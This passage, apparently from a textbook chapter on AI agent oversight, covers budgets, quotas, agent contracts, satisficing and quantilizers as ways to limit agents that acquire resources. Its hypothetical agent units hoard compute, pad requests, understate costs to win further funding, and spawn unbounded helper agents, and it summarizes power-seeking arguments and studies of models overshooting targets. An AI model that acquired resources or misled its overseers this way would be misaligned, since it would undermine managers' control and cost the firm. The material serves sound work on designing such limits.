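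## Budgets and hard quotas

A budget limits what the firm pays, and managers can set one without understanding the unit's work. If the delivery firm lets its procurement unit spend $2,400 a month, compute can cost at most $28,800 a year, however important the unit thinks it is.

### Spending and holdings

The managers still don't know how much compute the unit will hold by the end of that year. At $20 each, $2,400 buys 120 credits a month, and deliveries use 100. If credits don't expire, the stock grows by 20 a month. It reaches 240 after a year and 1,200 after five years, enough to run the firm for a year without buying anything. The unit never exceeds its budget. With a monthly limit $M$, a price $c$ and monthly use $u$, the stock after $t$ months can reach

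$$H(t) = H(0) + \left(\frac{M}{c} - u\right)t,$$

which grows without end whenever the budget buys more than the firm uses. If the price falls to $10 and nobody revises the budget, the monthly surplus jumps from 20 credits to 140.

A quota limits $H$ itself. If the managers allow at most 60 credits in stock, the surplus stops growing after three months. But a quota alone doesn't limit spending, because the unit could pay $200 for each credit, or run pointless jobs to make room for more. So the firm needs to limit both the stock and the spending.

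A budget limits what a unit keeps only when keeping it costs money. If a unit rents servers at $20 a month each, a monthly budget of $2,400 pays for 120, and the unit can't add another without giving one up, so the budget works as a quota. But a security unit can collect administrator passwords for every system in the firm without spending anything, so only a quota, such as five accounts at a time, would limit how many it holds.

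### Agent Contracts

In late 2025, two agents in a research system spent eleven days stuck asking each other for clarification. The engineers found out from a $47,000 bill. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) uses the case to introduce a framework that attaches limits to every job an agent does. A contract has seven parts, written $C = (I, O, S, R, T, \Phi, \Psi)$. The examples below are for an agent that recommends a new compute supplier to the delivery firm.

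| Part | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $I$, input | What the agent receives | Next quarter's expected need |
| $O$, output | The form and minimum quality of the result | A ranked shortlist with prices |
| $S$, skills | The tools and knowledge it may use | Web search, but not the payment system |
| $R$, resources | A cap on each resource | 100,000 tokens and 20 searches |
| $T$, time | When the contract starts and how long it lasts | Two hours |
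| $\Phi$, success criteria | Weighted conditions, enough of which fulfil the contract | Three valid quotes, all from firms that serve the region |
| $\Psi$, termination conditions | Events that end the contract whether or not the agent has succeeded | A manager cancels the search |

A contract begins as a draft. When someone activates it, the system reserves the resources and starts monitoring. The contract ends in one of four states: *fulfilled* if the agent meets the success criteria within its limits, *violated* if it reaches a resource cap first, *expired* if time runs out, and *terminated* if somebody cancels it. Each cap applies separately, so an agent that runs out of searches must stop even if it has most of its tokens left.

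The framework is better suited to a job with an end than to a standing duty, and Ye and Tan leave agents that operate continuously to future work. The managers could give the procurement unit a new contract each month, but the resource caps limit only what an agent consumes during a contract. Twelve contracts in a row could end as fulfilled while the stock of credits grew all year.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, drawn from the public records of 21 open-source projects. In its wider catalogue of 110 entries, the most common mechanism was the retry loop, in which an agent keeps paying for attempts at something that keeps failing. Khan searched for such failures, so the numbers don't show how common they are. The overruns are also accidents, and an agent can run up a bill in a loop without aiming to acquire anything that the money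 buys.

### Dividing one budget among several agents

An agent with a contract can hand parts of its job to other agents, each with its own contract. Ye and Tan's conservation rule holds that the agents together may not consume more of any resource than the system's budget:

$$\sum_j c_j^{(r)} \le B^{(r)} \quad \text{for every resource } r,$$

where $c_j^{(r)}$ is agent $j$'s consumption of resource $r$ and $B^{(r)}$ is the total budget for it. To enforce this, the system checks that the allocations an agent hands out never add up to more than it has. A capable agent may create as many helpers as it likes, but doing so doesn't get it any more resources.

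Suppose the procurement unit has 100,000 tokens for choosing a supplier. It holds back 10,000 as a reserve (Ye and Tan suggest 10–15%) and divides the remaining 90,000 in the ratio 3:2:1, based on each task's expected difficulty. The sub-agent that looks for offers gets 45,000, the one that compares them gets 30,000, and the one that writes the recommendation gets 15,000. The first uses its whole share. The second needs only 20,000, and its unused 10,000 goes into the reserve, which now holds 20,000. The third needs 22,000, so it draws 7,000 from the reserve. Together they have used 87,000 tokens, and 13,000 remain.

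If the unit can't estimate how hard the tasks are, it can divide the budget equally or let the sub-agents request what they need. Ye and Tan recommend capping these requests to prevent over-claiming.

Separate shares also prevent the overspending that can occur when several agents draw on one balance. Suppose two sub-agents each check a balance of $10 before making an $8 purchase. Both find enough money and buy, so the firm spends $16. When Khan tested agents that shared a budget without a safeguard, they overspent in all 30 runs. Three properly guarded versions never did, including an ordinary counter with a lock that admits one agent at a time. Khan's own software makes the error harder to commit, because a program that copies a budget, or spends it after giving it away, won't compile.

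### Soft and hard enforcement

Under soft enforcement, the system shows the agent its remaining budget and relies on the agent to economize. Earlier research that Ye and Tan cite found that language models often exceed a stated budget when it is tight. Under hard enforcement, a separate program adds up consumption after every action and halts the agent when the total reaches a limit, whether or not the agent cooperates. The framework uses both, so an agent has some warning before it has to stop.

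An agent can exceed even a hard token limit by up to one call's usage, because the monitor receives the token count for each call to the language model only when the call ends. An agent that has used 38,000 of its 40,000 tokens may make another call. If that call uses 15,000, the total is 53,000, and the monitor can only block the next call.

Khan's software makes a cautious estimate of each call's cost beforehand and refuses the call if the estimate exceeds the remaining budget. In 160 runs with commercial models, every run stayed within its cap and the software never wrongly refused a call. However, the standard method reserves four to six times the actual cost, so an agent with $4 left might be unable to make a $1 call. Counting the tokens with the provider's own tool brings the estimate close to the real cost, but adds roughly one to two seconds to each call. Neither method gives a firm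 cap for models that reason before they answer, since providers bill for hidden reasoning that the usual limit on output doesn't cover. Khan relies mainly on the provider's own controls for those models.

Most purchases are easier to limit than tokens because their price is known in advance. A payment system can refuse an order for servers before any money is spent, although a unit may split a large order into parts too small to trigger a check. Cloud services that charge by use are more like tokens, because the firm learns the cost afterwards.

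A hard limit also needs a way to stop work safely. If the monitor halts a reliability unit halfway through moving the route planner to a new server, the halt may cause the outage that the unit was meant to prevent. Before the unit begins a step, it should have to set aside enough of its budget to finish or undo that step.

### What the experiments found

Ye and Tan's largest test used 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code, and another ran it against test cases and either approved it or sent it back. The agents attempted each problem twice, once with a contract and once without. The contract allowed 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and the agents received messages showing how much of each remained. Without a contract, they had no token limit and up to six rounds.

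| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

With contracts, token use fell by 90% and its variance by a factor of 525. Without them, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, twice the average, so much of the saving probably came from avoiding a few very long runs. The agents solved 37 of the 70 problems with contracts and 42 without. That difference could easily be chance ($p = 0.13$), but the sample is too small to rule out a real loss of that size.

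The 50,000-token cap can't have produced the saving, because the standard deviation with contracts was only about 3,200 tokens, too small for any of the 70 runs to have reached the cap. The agents must have used fewer tokens because of the contracts' other terms, such as the limit on rounds and the messages about the budget, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

The second experiment tested the conservation rule on 50 research topics. A researcher, an analyst and a report writer shared up to 100,000 tokens, and their allocations never added up to more than the total. Since the software checked the sum before issuing each allocation, this mainly shows that the check worked. Consumption was harder to control, and one agent used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000 before the monitor halted it. The 16,000 excess was more than a 15% reserve would have covered, so the whole system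 could have stayed within its budget only if the other agents used less than their shares.

Two smaller tests show how tighter limits affect performance. Agents solved 70% of 50 logic puzzles when they had 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, and 86% when they had 90 seconds and moderate reasoning. In 24 crisis communication exercises, contracts reduced token use by 23% with no detectable loss of quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its own drafts and never submitted anything.

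These results are good evidence that outside limits can stop loops and make costs more predictable. They are much weaker evidence about a unit that gains by acquiring things, because none of the agents could keep tokens for later, earn a better score by holding more, or try to get a larger budget from a manager. A closer test would cap the spending of agents that buy and store goods, as in the Beer Game, the supply-chain simulation that Long and colleagues used. Human institutions provide better evidence of what happens when people want more than their budget allows.

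### Spending money before it expires

Most US government departments lose any money they haven't spent by the end of the fiscal year. A cautious official keeps some back in case of an emergency, but on the last day she no longer needs a reserve. Any purchase that helps her department at all is then better for the department than returning the money, even if it is worth far less than it costs.

Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that federal procurement spending in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. The last month accounted for 16.5% of the year's spending, about twice its even share, according to the American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017). A year-end rush isn't necessarily wasteful, since officials might schedule sensible purchases for then. But the information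 technology projects that agencies bought at year's end also had substantially lower quality ratings, as one would expect if agencies were spending to avoid losing the money.

The procurement unit could do the same. If it has $3,000 left in the last week of December, it can use the money before it expires to buy 150 credits, which don't expire. A rule that was supposed to limit spending would then have increased what the unit holds.

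The proposed remedy is rollover, which lets an agency carry unused money into the next year. The Department of Justice could already do this with some of its technology money, and Liebman and Mahoney found only a small year-end rise in its technology spending. This supports the remedy, but one department with a special arrangement can't show how well rollover would work elsewhere. According to a summary of the research by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, Congress would have to promise not to cut later budgets by the amount carried over, or agencies would probably refuse the offer. Rollover also weakens Congress's control and may encourage officials to put off spending.

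Unlimited rollover is a bad idea for a unit that wants to accumulate, because the unit could save enough for one enormous purchase. Managers could let it carry over at most one month's budget, with the rest returning to a common fund. They also have to avoid treating low spending as proof that the unit needs less. Otherwise a unit that values its budget will spend everything, whether or not the money expires.

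Expiry doesn't always cause a rush. The agents in Ye and Tan's coding experiment also lost whatever they didn't use, yet they used only 7% of their tokens on average. They had no use for extra tokens once they had finished the job, whereas extra credits raise the score of a unit that the managers judge by how much it acquires.

### Padded requests

A unit that expects to get less than it asks for may pad its budget request, as tasks inflate their orders in a shortage. If managers usually cut a fifth, a unit that needs $2,000 will ask for $2,500. Managers may notice the padding and cut more deeply, which penalizes any unit that gave an honest figure.

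Capping requests, as Ye and Tan suggest, limits the damage but doesn't reveal the real need. Another remedy is to make an accurate forecast the unit's best choice. Soviet planners introduced a bonus formula of this kind in the early 1970s to get factories to disclose how much they could produce. Adapted to a budget, it charges a unit that forecasts $f$ and spends $x$ a penalty of

$$\beta f + \gamma\,(x - f) \ \text{ if } x > f, \qquad \beta f - \alpha\,(f - x) \ \text{ if } x \le f,$$

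where $0 < \alpha < \beta < \gamma$. Take $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$, and suppose that the unit needs $2,000.

| Forecast | Penalty if the unit spends $2,000 |
|---|---|
| $1,500 | $2,500 |
| $2,000 | $2,000 |
| $2,500 | $2,250 |

The honest forecast costs the unit least, and whatever the forecast, the unit still gains by spending less. If the unit is unsure of its needs, its best forecast is the amount that will be enough with probability $(\gamma - \beta)/(\gamma - \alpha)$, which is two thirds here. The managers can raise that probability by charging more for overruns.

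In laboratory experiments in the 1980s, accounting researchers found that such formulas could reduce padding, though not reliably among risk-averse people. A more basic weakness is that the formula works only if the penalty matters more to the procurement unit than the extra compute. A unit whose score rises with every purchase may accept the penalty.

AI agents with nothing to gain from padding their requests seem to underestimate what they need. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, work through tasks without a budget, then showed each model its own record up to a given point and asked how much more it would need to finish, or whether finishing was impossible. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, web research, software repairs and managing a simulated warehouse. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models guessed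 too low more often than too high. They would have gained nothing from a higher estimate, so this doesn't show that a unit with an incentive to pad would be honest, but it does mean that managers can't assume every request is too large.

### The soft budget constraint

A unit that asks for too little will come back for more, and the managers' response determines whether the original limit holds. The Hungarian economist János Kornai coined the term *soft budget constraint* to describe state-owned firms in socialist economies, which could lose money year after year because they expected the state to cover their losses. The state might do this through a subsidy, a tax exemption or a loan that nobody expected the firm to repay. Firms that expected a rescue had little reason to control their costs.

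*Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Maskin, Kornai and Roland, 2003) explains how a funder can end up in this position without being corrupt or sentimental. Suppose the delivery firm's reliability unit offers to rebuild the route planner for $10,000, knowing that the real cost is $18,000. The new planner would be worth $14,000 to the firm. Once the unit has spent the first $10,000, the managers can pay another $8,000 for a planner worth $14,000, or stop and get nothing. They pay, and the firm ends up $4,000 worse off than if it had never started. The same trap exists whenever the remaining cost is less than the benefit but the total cost is more. A unit that understands this can get almost any project approved by understating its price.

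A unit that overspends won't believe its managers' threat to refuse it more money, because refusing will be the worse choice when they have to decide. Dividing the funding can make the threat credible. In a model that Maskin and colleagues discuss, a small bank that can't finance a rescue alone has to bring in another lender and share the proceeds, so bad projects are less likely to get a second loan. Borrowers who foresee this don't propose them. Divided funding can also end good projects that ran over budget through bad luck. Most of the practical evidence comes from Eastern Europe in the 1990s, where governments cut subsidies while also privatizing firms and opening markets, so the effect of harder budgets is hard to isolate.

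The delivery firm needs reliability work, but it can replace this particular agent, an option a government doesn't have with a large state factory. The managers could pay to finish the route planner but give the work to another agent, so that the unit that misstated the cost gains nothing. The new agent should start from a fresh summary of the project, because Menon and colleagues found that some models continue a predecessor's drift when they take over its record.

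Someone other than the unit should also judge whether the project is worth finishing. In runs that eventually failed, the models that Lin and colleagues tested still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their warnings were still worth acting on, since stopping a run as soon as the model called it impossible would have saved 28–64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, while lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

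### Choosing the level when need is uncertain

Past spending is often the best starting point for a budget. In the warehouse simulation, the agents bought and distributed stock over 24 weeks, and Lin and colleagues tracked their spending and use of storage space. The best model's estimated range for its remaining needs contained the true figure about half the time, and the worst models' ranges only 17% of the time. For spending, a straight-line projection was often as accurate as the agent. It multiplies the average spent per period so far by the number of periods left, which managers can do from the invoices without asking the unit. The agents usually predicted storage better than the projection did, so their estimates may be more useful for setting quotas than budgets.

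Covering the remaining uncertainty once for the whole firm is cheaper than covering it separately for each unit. Suppose the monthly needs of the procurement, security and reliability units each vary with a standard deviation of $300, and the managers want enough money 95% of the time. Giving every unit its own margin takes $3 \times 1.64 \times 300$, or about $1,480. If the needs are independent, a shared reserve of $\sqrt{3} \times 1.64 \times 300$, or about $850, gives the firm as a whole the same protection, because a bad month for one unit will often be an ordinary month for the others. The shared reserve would be too small if a serious attack raised all three needs at once, which could happen. In either case, the authorizer should hold the reserve, or the units will compete to spend it first.

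The right level for a cap also depends on what the managers want it to do. If it only has to catch runaway loops, it can be set far above normal use. A poor estimate of need then does little harm, and an honest unit has no reason to pad its request. But a unit that tends to accumulate resources will spend up to any cap, so a generous cap also needs a strict quota on holdings. Under a cap of $4,000 a month, the procurement unit could buy 200 credits for the Christmas rush. A quota of 120 credits in stock would stop it from using the same allowance to hoard in February.

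## Satisficing targets

A quota keeps the procurement unit from hoarding, but the unit would start again if the managers lifted the quota. A satisficing target is meant to remove the unit's reason to hoard.

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term *satisficing* in the 1950s for seeking an option that meets a standard, which he called an aspiration level, rather than the best one. Someone selling a house might set an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it, because she doesn't know what later buyers would offer and finding out would take time.

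### Four designs under one name

AI researchers have since applied the word, or a similar one, to agents that behave quite differently. In the table, $U$ is the result, $T$ is the target, $E$ is the expected (average) value and $P$ is probability.

| Design | Rule |
|---|---|
| Stop at the first acceptable option | Consider options in turn and take the first with $E[U] \ge T$ |
| Maximize a utility that levels off | Make $E[\min(U, T)]$ as large as possible |
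| Maximize the chance of meeting the target | Make $P(U \ge T)$ as large as possible |
| Keep the expected result within a range | Choose so that $a \le E[U] \le b$ |

Suppose the delivery firm's managers want the route planner to be available 99.9% of the time, which allows 43.2 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. The reliability unit can run several copies of the planner, called replicas, on separate servers. Each replica is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, and customers notice only when all of them are down at once.

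| Replicas | Availability | Average downtime per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 432 minutes |
| 2 | 99.99% | 4.3 minutes |
| 3 | 99.9999% | 2.6 seconds |

An agent that stops at the first acceptable option stops at two replicas, while one that maximizes its chance of meeting the target keeps adding more. Two replicas average 4.3 minutes of downtime, but a bad month could still exceed the target of 43.2 minutes. The chance of a month with ten times the average is at most one in ten, by Markov's inequality, which holds for any quantity that can't be negative. A third replica lowers that bound to one in 1,000 and a fourth to one in 100,000. The chance of missing the target never quite reaches zero, so the maximizing agent always has a reason to add another replica.

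A utility function that levels off has the same problem, because the chance of a bad month always keeps the average slightly below $T$. The procurement unit could stop when its score leveled off because it could count its compute exactly, but nobody can know in advance how many outages there will be next month.

Charging the unit for what it uses solves most of this. Suppose meeting the target adds $5,000 to the unit's monthly score and each replica subtracts $200. The third replica is worth at most $500, because it removes at most a one-in-ten risk of missing the target. The fourth is worth at most $5, so the unit stops at three or fewer. The managers could also ask for 90% confidence of meeting the target, rather than the highest possible confidence, which two replicas would provide.

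An agent might have to keep expected availability between 99.9% and 99.95%. Running two replicas all the time would exceed that range, so the agent would switch the second one off for one to two hours a day. That seems perverse for a route planner, but engineers do something similar on purpose for some services.

### When nothing is good enough

A rule that stops at the first acceptable option never stops if there isn't one. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study this in a simple learning rule. An agent repeatedly chooses among options whose success rates it doesn't know. It gives each option $i$ the value

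$$I_i = \rho_i(\bar r_i - S),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the option's share of all trials so far, $\bar r_i$ is its observed success rate and $S$ is the aspiration level. The agent then picks the option with the highest value.

Suppose the procurement unit wants a supplier that fills 90% of urgent orders within an hour. Supplier A has filled 85% of 80 orders, and supplier B has filled 75% of 20. A's value is $0.8 \times (-0.05) = -0.04$ and B's is $0.2 \times (-0.15) = -0.03$, so the unit orders from B, despite its lower fill rate, because it has tried B less. With an aspiration level of 80%, A's value becomes $+0.04$ and B's $-0.01$, and the unit stays with A. In simulations, Shinriki and colleagues found that exploration did not settle when the aspiration level was unattainable, and that adjusting the level to the evidence reduced the agent's losses.

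Simon also expected aspiration levels to fall when acceptable options are hard to find and rise when they are easy to find. The upward adjustment is awkward for the delivery firm, because a unit that raises its own target after every success has an open-ended mandate again. Only the authorizer should raise or lower the target.

### Would a satisficer build a maximizer?

Even a satisficer with a fixed, attainable target may reach it in an immoderate way. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong made this argument on the forum LessWrong in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). His satisficer accepts any action that brings expected utility up to a threshold. With a target of nine paperclips, it is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten. The argument has three steps:

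1. By the standard of $U$, an agent that maximizes $U$ does at least as well on average as one that satisfices.
2. So if some strategy reaches the threshold, handing the job to a maximizer reaches it too.
3. If building a maximizer is easier than working out the strategy, it is the simplest way to meet the target.

The reliability unit could meet its 99.9% target by creating another agent, telling it to prevent outages at any cost and giving it the firm's bank details. Nothing in the target counts against this. (Such a helper may also carry on after the job is done, a problem that belongs with the other ways around a limit.)

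Several readers objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong agreed that it would be indifferent and would need a way to break ties. In that case, the title overstates the argument, which shows only that the agent has no reason *against* becoming a maximizer. He returned to this gap in a 2015 post, *Satisficers' undefined behaviour*, one of several he wrote on the subject that are listed in LessWrong's *Satisficer* index.

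Another reader found a case where a satisficer does have a positive reason to rewrite itself as a maximizer. Sally, whose target is nine paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses the nine. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would take the nine, so her expected prize is $\tfrac12(8) + \tfrac12(9) = 8.5$, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten and expect exactly 9, so she rewrites herself before the toss. A satisficer that could commit to a whole strategy in advance wouldn't need to rewrite itself, but it would make the same choices as the maximizer.

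A different objection is that Armstrong applied the threshold to expected utility instead of to utility itself. His satisficer would accept a $10^{-100}$ chance of $10^{101}$ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. An agent that maximizes $E[\min(U, 9)]$ rejects that gamble and makes nine. But this agent is a maximizer with a bounded utility, and as Armstrong noted, it may go on obsessively counting its paperclips. He and his critic eventually agreed that their dispute was mostly over which of these agents should be called a satisficer.

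Armstrong's 2017 post *Agents that don't become maximisers* describes a class of agents to which his argument does not apply. They maximize $f(E[U])$, where $f$ is not monotonic. For example, an agent that wants $E[U]$ to be 0.5, when the only available values of $U$ are 0 and 1, does best by tossing a fair coin to choose between them. If it handed the job to a maximizer of $U$, it would get 1 and miss its target. The agent avoids this because its target sets an upper limit on $E[U]$, which a minimum standard lacks.

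### What retargetability implies for satisficers

Armstrong assumes that the satisficer can rewrite itself or build other agents. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) reach a related conclusion without that assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They call a decision rule retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if swapping the values of outcomes can move the agent's choice from the first set to the second.

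In their example, Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and finish with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to death, cherry and apple. A satisficer that chooses at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always survives in the two cases where death is worth 0. In the other four, death is one of two acceptable outcomes, so the satisficer survives half the time, and death is never more likely than survival.

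If a set $B$ contains $n$ copies of a set $A$, then among all the reorderings of any utility function, at least $n$ times as many favour $B$ as favour $A$. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for maximizers, minimizers and satisficers. They say that all three kinds of agent tend to seek power, because an agent can reach a larger set of outcomes if it stays alive and keeps its options open.

"Seek" is a strong word for a satisficer. Averaged over the six orders, the satisficing Pac-Man survives two times in three, as often as an agent that picks an outcome at random. The theorem shows only that a threshold doesn't steer the satisficer away from options, not that the satisficer strives for them. The theorem also counts possible goals, so Thorstad's objection to such counting applies here too.

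The proof for satisficers assumes that the agent breaks ties by choosing uniformly among acceptable options, using no information except their expected utility. It therefore doesn't cover an agent told to take the *cheapest* acceptable option. Under that instruction, the reliability unit would choose two replicas, and the over-ambitious helper agent would be a poor choice, provided that the cost figure includes everything the helper might do. Cost figures are rarely that complete. For example, the cheapest way to get a second server might be to use another company's without permission.

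### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016 to deal with harms that nobody has listed. It starts from a base distribution $\gamma$ over actions, such as the purchase orders that experienced human buyers would place. A $q$-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ as measured by $\gamma$, and picks one at random according to $\gamma$. With $q = 0.1$, it picks from the top tenth of the orders those buyers would place.

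Because the quantilizer only discards actions and rescales the rest, no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. So for any cost $c$ that is never negative,

$$E_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,E_\gamma[c].$$

If human buyers place a ruinous order once in 100,000 times, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ does so at most once in 10,000. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know which orders are ruinous. A maximizer has no such limit, because it places a ruinous order every time that order gets the best score.

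The bound is only as good as the base distribution, and it weakens as $q$ shrinks and the quantilizer gets closer to maximizing. It also weakens over repeated decisions. If the procurement unit quantilizes ten orders separately, a disaster that requires a particular combination of all ten could become up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as it was among human buyers. A quantilizer also has no built-in threshold for when a score is high enough. If the score still rises with every purchase, it will choose from the largest orders that people place. This is probably far better than buying without limit, but the quantilizer still needs a sensible score.

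### Aiming at a range

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, developed an agent that does have a notion of enough. Its instruction is a set of acceptable expected totals, called an aspiration set, which may cover several quantities at once. One of their examples is to buy ten oranges or apples, in any mixture, for at most €1 each:

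$$\{(o, a, c) : o, a \ge 0;\; c \le o + a = 10\}.$$

If the target is ten oranges, ending up with eleven is as much a failure as ending up with nine. The procedure never combines oranges, apples and money into one score.

The agent first uses a model of its environment to work out which expected totals are achievable from each situation. At every step it freely chooses a candidate action and finds other actions that would shift the expected total in the opposite direction. It then picks randomly among the candidate and these alternatives, with probabilities that keep the expected total inside the aspiration set. Before the next step it updates the set to account for what has happened.

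Suppose the procurement unit has to acquire 100 credits on average in a single purchase, and suppliers sell blocks of 90 and 200. If its free choice is the block of 90, it buys that block with probability $\tfrac{10}{11}$ and the block of 200 with probability $\tfrac{1}{11}$, since $\tfrac{10}{11}(90) + \tfrac{1}{11}(200) = 100$.

The example also shows the weakness of targeting an average, since the firm gets twice what it needs one month in eleven. Dima and colleagues suggest using the free choice to limit such swings, to favour actions close to a default policy learned from people, or to avoid situations from which a malfunction could throw the environment into disorder. They warn against fully maximizing any of these safety criteria, because that would bring back the problem they set out to avoid.

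Their proof guarantees that the agent meets any achievable aspiration, but only if the world is finite and never returns to an earlier state, and the agent knows its probabilities. A delivery firm, for example, does not know the probability of a cyberattack on a supplier. The proof is also about planning, so its guarantee does not extend to a language model that has only been given the instruction "buy about 100".

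### Error budgets and deliberate outages

Google's reliability engineers have for years treated an availability target as both a minimum and a maximum, a practice they describe in the book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). Falling short annoys users, and exceeding the target by a lot means that engineers have given up new features or spent money for reliability that few people notice. A user whose phone works 99% of the time can't tell a service that is up 99.99% of the time from one that is up 99.999%.

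The error budget is the gap between the target and 100%. If a service has to answer 99.999% of queries in a quarter, it may fail on 0.001%, and a fault that affects 0.0002% uses up a fifth of the budget. Developers may release new versions of the software until the budget runs out. Releases then stop until the service is back within its target. An automatic monitoring system measures the failures, so neither the developers nor the reliability engineers decide how much of the budget is left.

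In the delivery firm, this would let the reliability unit use its remaining downtime allowance to install updates. If the route planner has been down for four minutes by the last week of the month, 39 minutes are left. The unit could no longer refuse every change on the grounds that it might cause an outage, because the plan allows for some outages.

Google went further with Chubby, a service that helps programs on many machines agree on things like which of them is in charge. Its global version failed so rarely that other teams built systems that couldn't work without it. When it did fail, the users of those systems suffered. So in any quarter when real failures haven't used up Chubby's allowed downtime, engineers take it down on purpose. The outage reveals unsafe dependencies while people are ready to deal with them.

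This is an unusual case. Chubby's extra reliability did harm because other teams came to rely on it, but nobody suffers if the route planner exceeds its target for a month. A unit that loses points for exceeding its target could also score well by crashing the planner at eight in the morning, when the vans are leaving. The managers should decide whether a deliberate outage is worth having and when it happens. For most services, it is enough to give no credit for reliability above the target and to charge for the resources used.

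### How much security is enough?

Availability is easy to measure, but a security unit can't say that its systems are 99.9% secure. It can instead use an economic rule and stop spending when the next dollar of protection would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed that, under certain assumptions, this point comes surprisingly early.

Let $\ell_0$ be the yearly loss the firm expects from a type of breach if it does nothing, which is the breach's probability times its damage. Spending $z$ lowers this loss to $\ell(z)$. The firm wants to minimize $\ell(z) + z$, so at the best level $z^*$ one more dollar prevents one dollar of loss. Assume that each dollar removes a proportion of the *remaining* loss, and that this proportion never rises as spending grows. Let $a$ be the proportion at $z^*$ and $\ell^*$ the loss that remains there. Then $a\ell^*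 = 1$.

Earlier dollars removed at least the proportion $a$, so $\ell^* \le \ell_0 e^{-az^*}$. Rearranging, and replacing $1/a$ with $\ell^*$, gives

$$z^* \le \ell^* \ln\frac{\ell_0}{\ell^*}.$$

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of $\ell_0/e$, about 37% of $\ell_0$, when $\ell^* = \ell_0/e$. Gordon and Loeb proved the result for two families of curves, and mathematicians later extended it to the broader condition used here.

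Suppose the delivery firm faces a 2% yearly chance of a $1 million breach, an expected loss of $20,000 a year. The ceiling on security spending is then about $7,360. If each fixed amount the firm spends halves the remaining risk, the best total to spend depends on the size of that amount.

| Cost of halving the risk | Best yearly spending |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | $3,790 |
| $5,000 | $7,360 |
| $10,000 | $4,710 |
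| $15,000 | Nothing |

So 37% is a ceiling. A firm that always spent that much would usually overspend, because a little spending is enough when protection is cheap, and protection isn't worth buying when it is very expensive.

The assumption doesn't hold for some kinds of protection. If a new login system costs $15,000, removes the whole risk when complete and does nothing when half built, the firm should pay for it, even though the cost is 75% of the expected loss. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that the best spending can reach 50% of the expected loss even under Gordon and Loeb's original general conditions, and can approach 100% under slightly looser ones. The model also assumes that attackers don't change their plans in response to the firm's defences, and that the firm cares only about average losses, which isn't true if one breach would bankrupt it. Customers' losses have to be included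 in $\ell_0$, or the firm will protect customers too little.

The bigger difficulty for the managers is that the ceiling is a fraction of the expected loss, which the security unit is best placed to estimate. If the unit reports an expected loss of $60,000, the ceiling rises to about $22,000. The assessor who judges the unit's threat reports should therefore also estimate the expected loss.

### Can AI systems hold a bounded target?

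All of these designs assume that an agent follows its rule. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models do, running GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku through simple simulations, ten times each for 100 steps. In one simulation, the model had to keep a quantity near a target of 100 while random changes moved it up and down by a few points. The model could add to the quantity but not subtract from it, so when the level was too high it only had to wait. Both models mostly succeeded.

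Both models did worse with two such quantities, at times pushing one far past its target, usually after a period of correct behaviour. In one run, GPT-4o mini controlled both quantities well for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second and finished 227 above the target. In another, it increased its additions by five at a time, from 15 to more than 300, and ended 10,978 above a target of 100. The simulation reported the size of the error at every step.

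A further test had no fixed target. At each step, the models divided ten units between two goods. Each extra unit of a good was worth less than the last, so a balanced supply was best. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began sensibly, but after ten steps it put everything into the first good and finished with 1,076 of it and 154 of the other. An explicit hint to keep the two in balance improved performance but did not eliminate the failures.

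Pihlakas and Kuriakose published these runs as illustrations and did not report how often each failure occurred. Both models were small and dated from 2024. In the simulated investment fund, most of the newer models that Menon and colleagues tested drifted much less than GPT-4o mini. The runs therefore show that a model can understand a bounded target and still abandon it, but they are poor evidence of how a current model would behave. One proposed explanation, which Arike and colleagues also suspected, is that a model imitates its own recent actions. The BioBlue tasks didn't require memory of earlier steps. If this explanation is right, managers could help a unit keep to its target by giving it the current level and the target each time and leaving out its order history.

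A target can also fail during training. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents in small grid worlds, where they had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Each agent was rewarded for finishing and for relieving three needs that grew over time. The second reward was the fall in total need, so over an episode it could never add up to more than the agent's starting need of 0.75. Some agents also had an action that reset their needs to zero without achieving anything.

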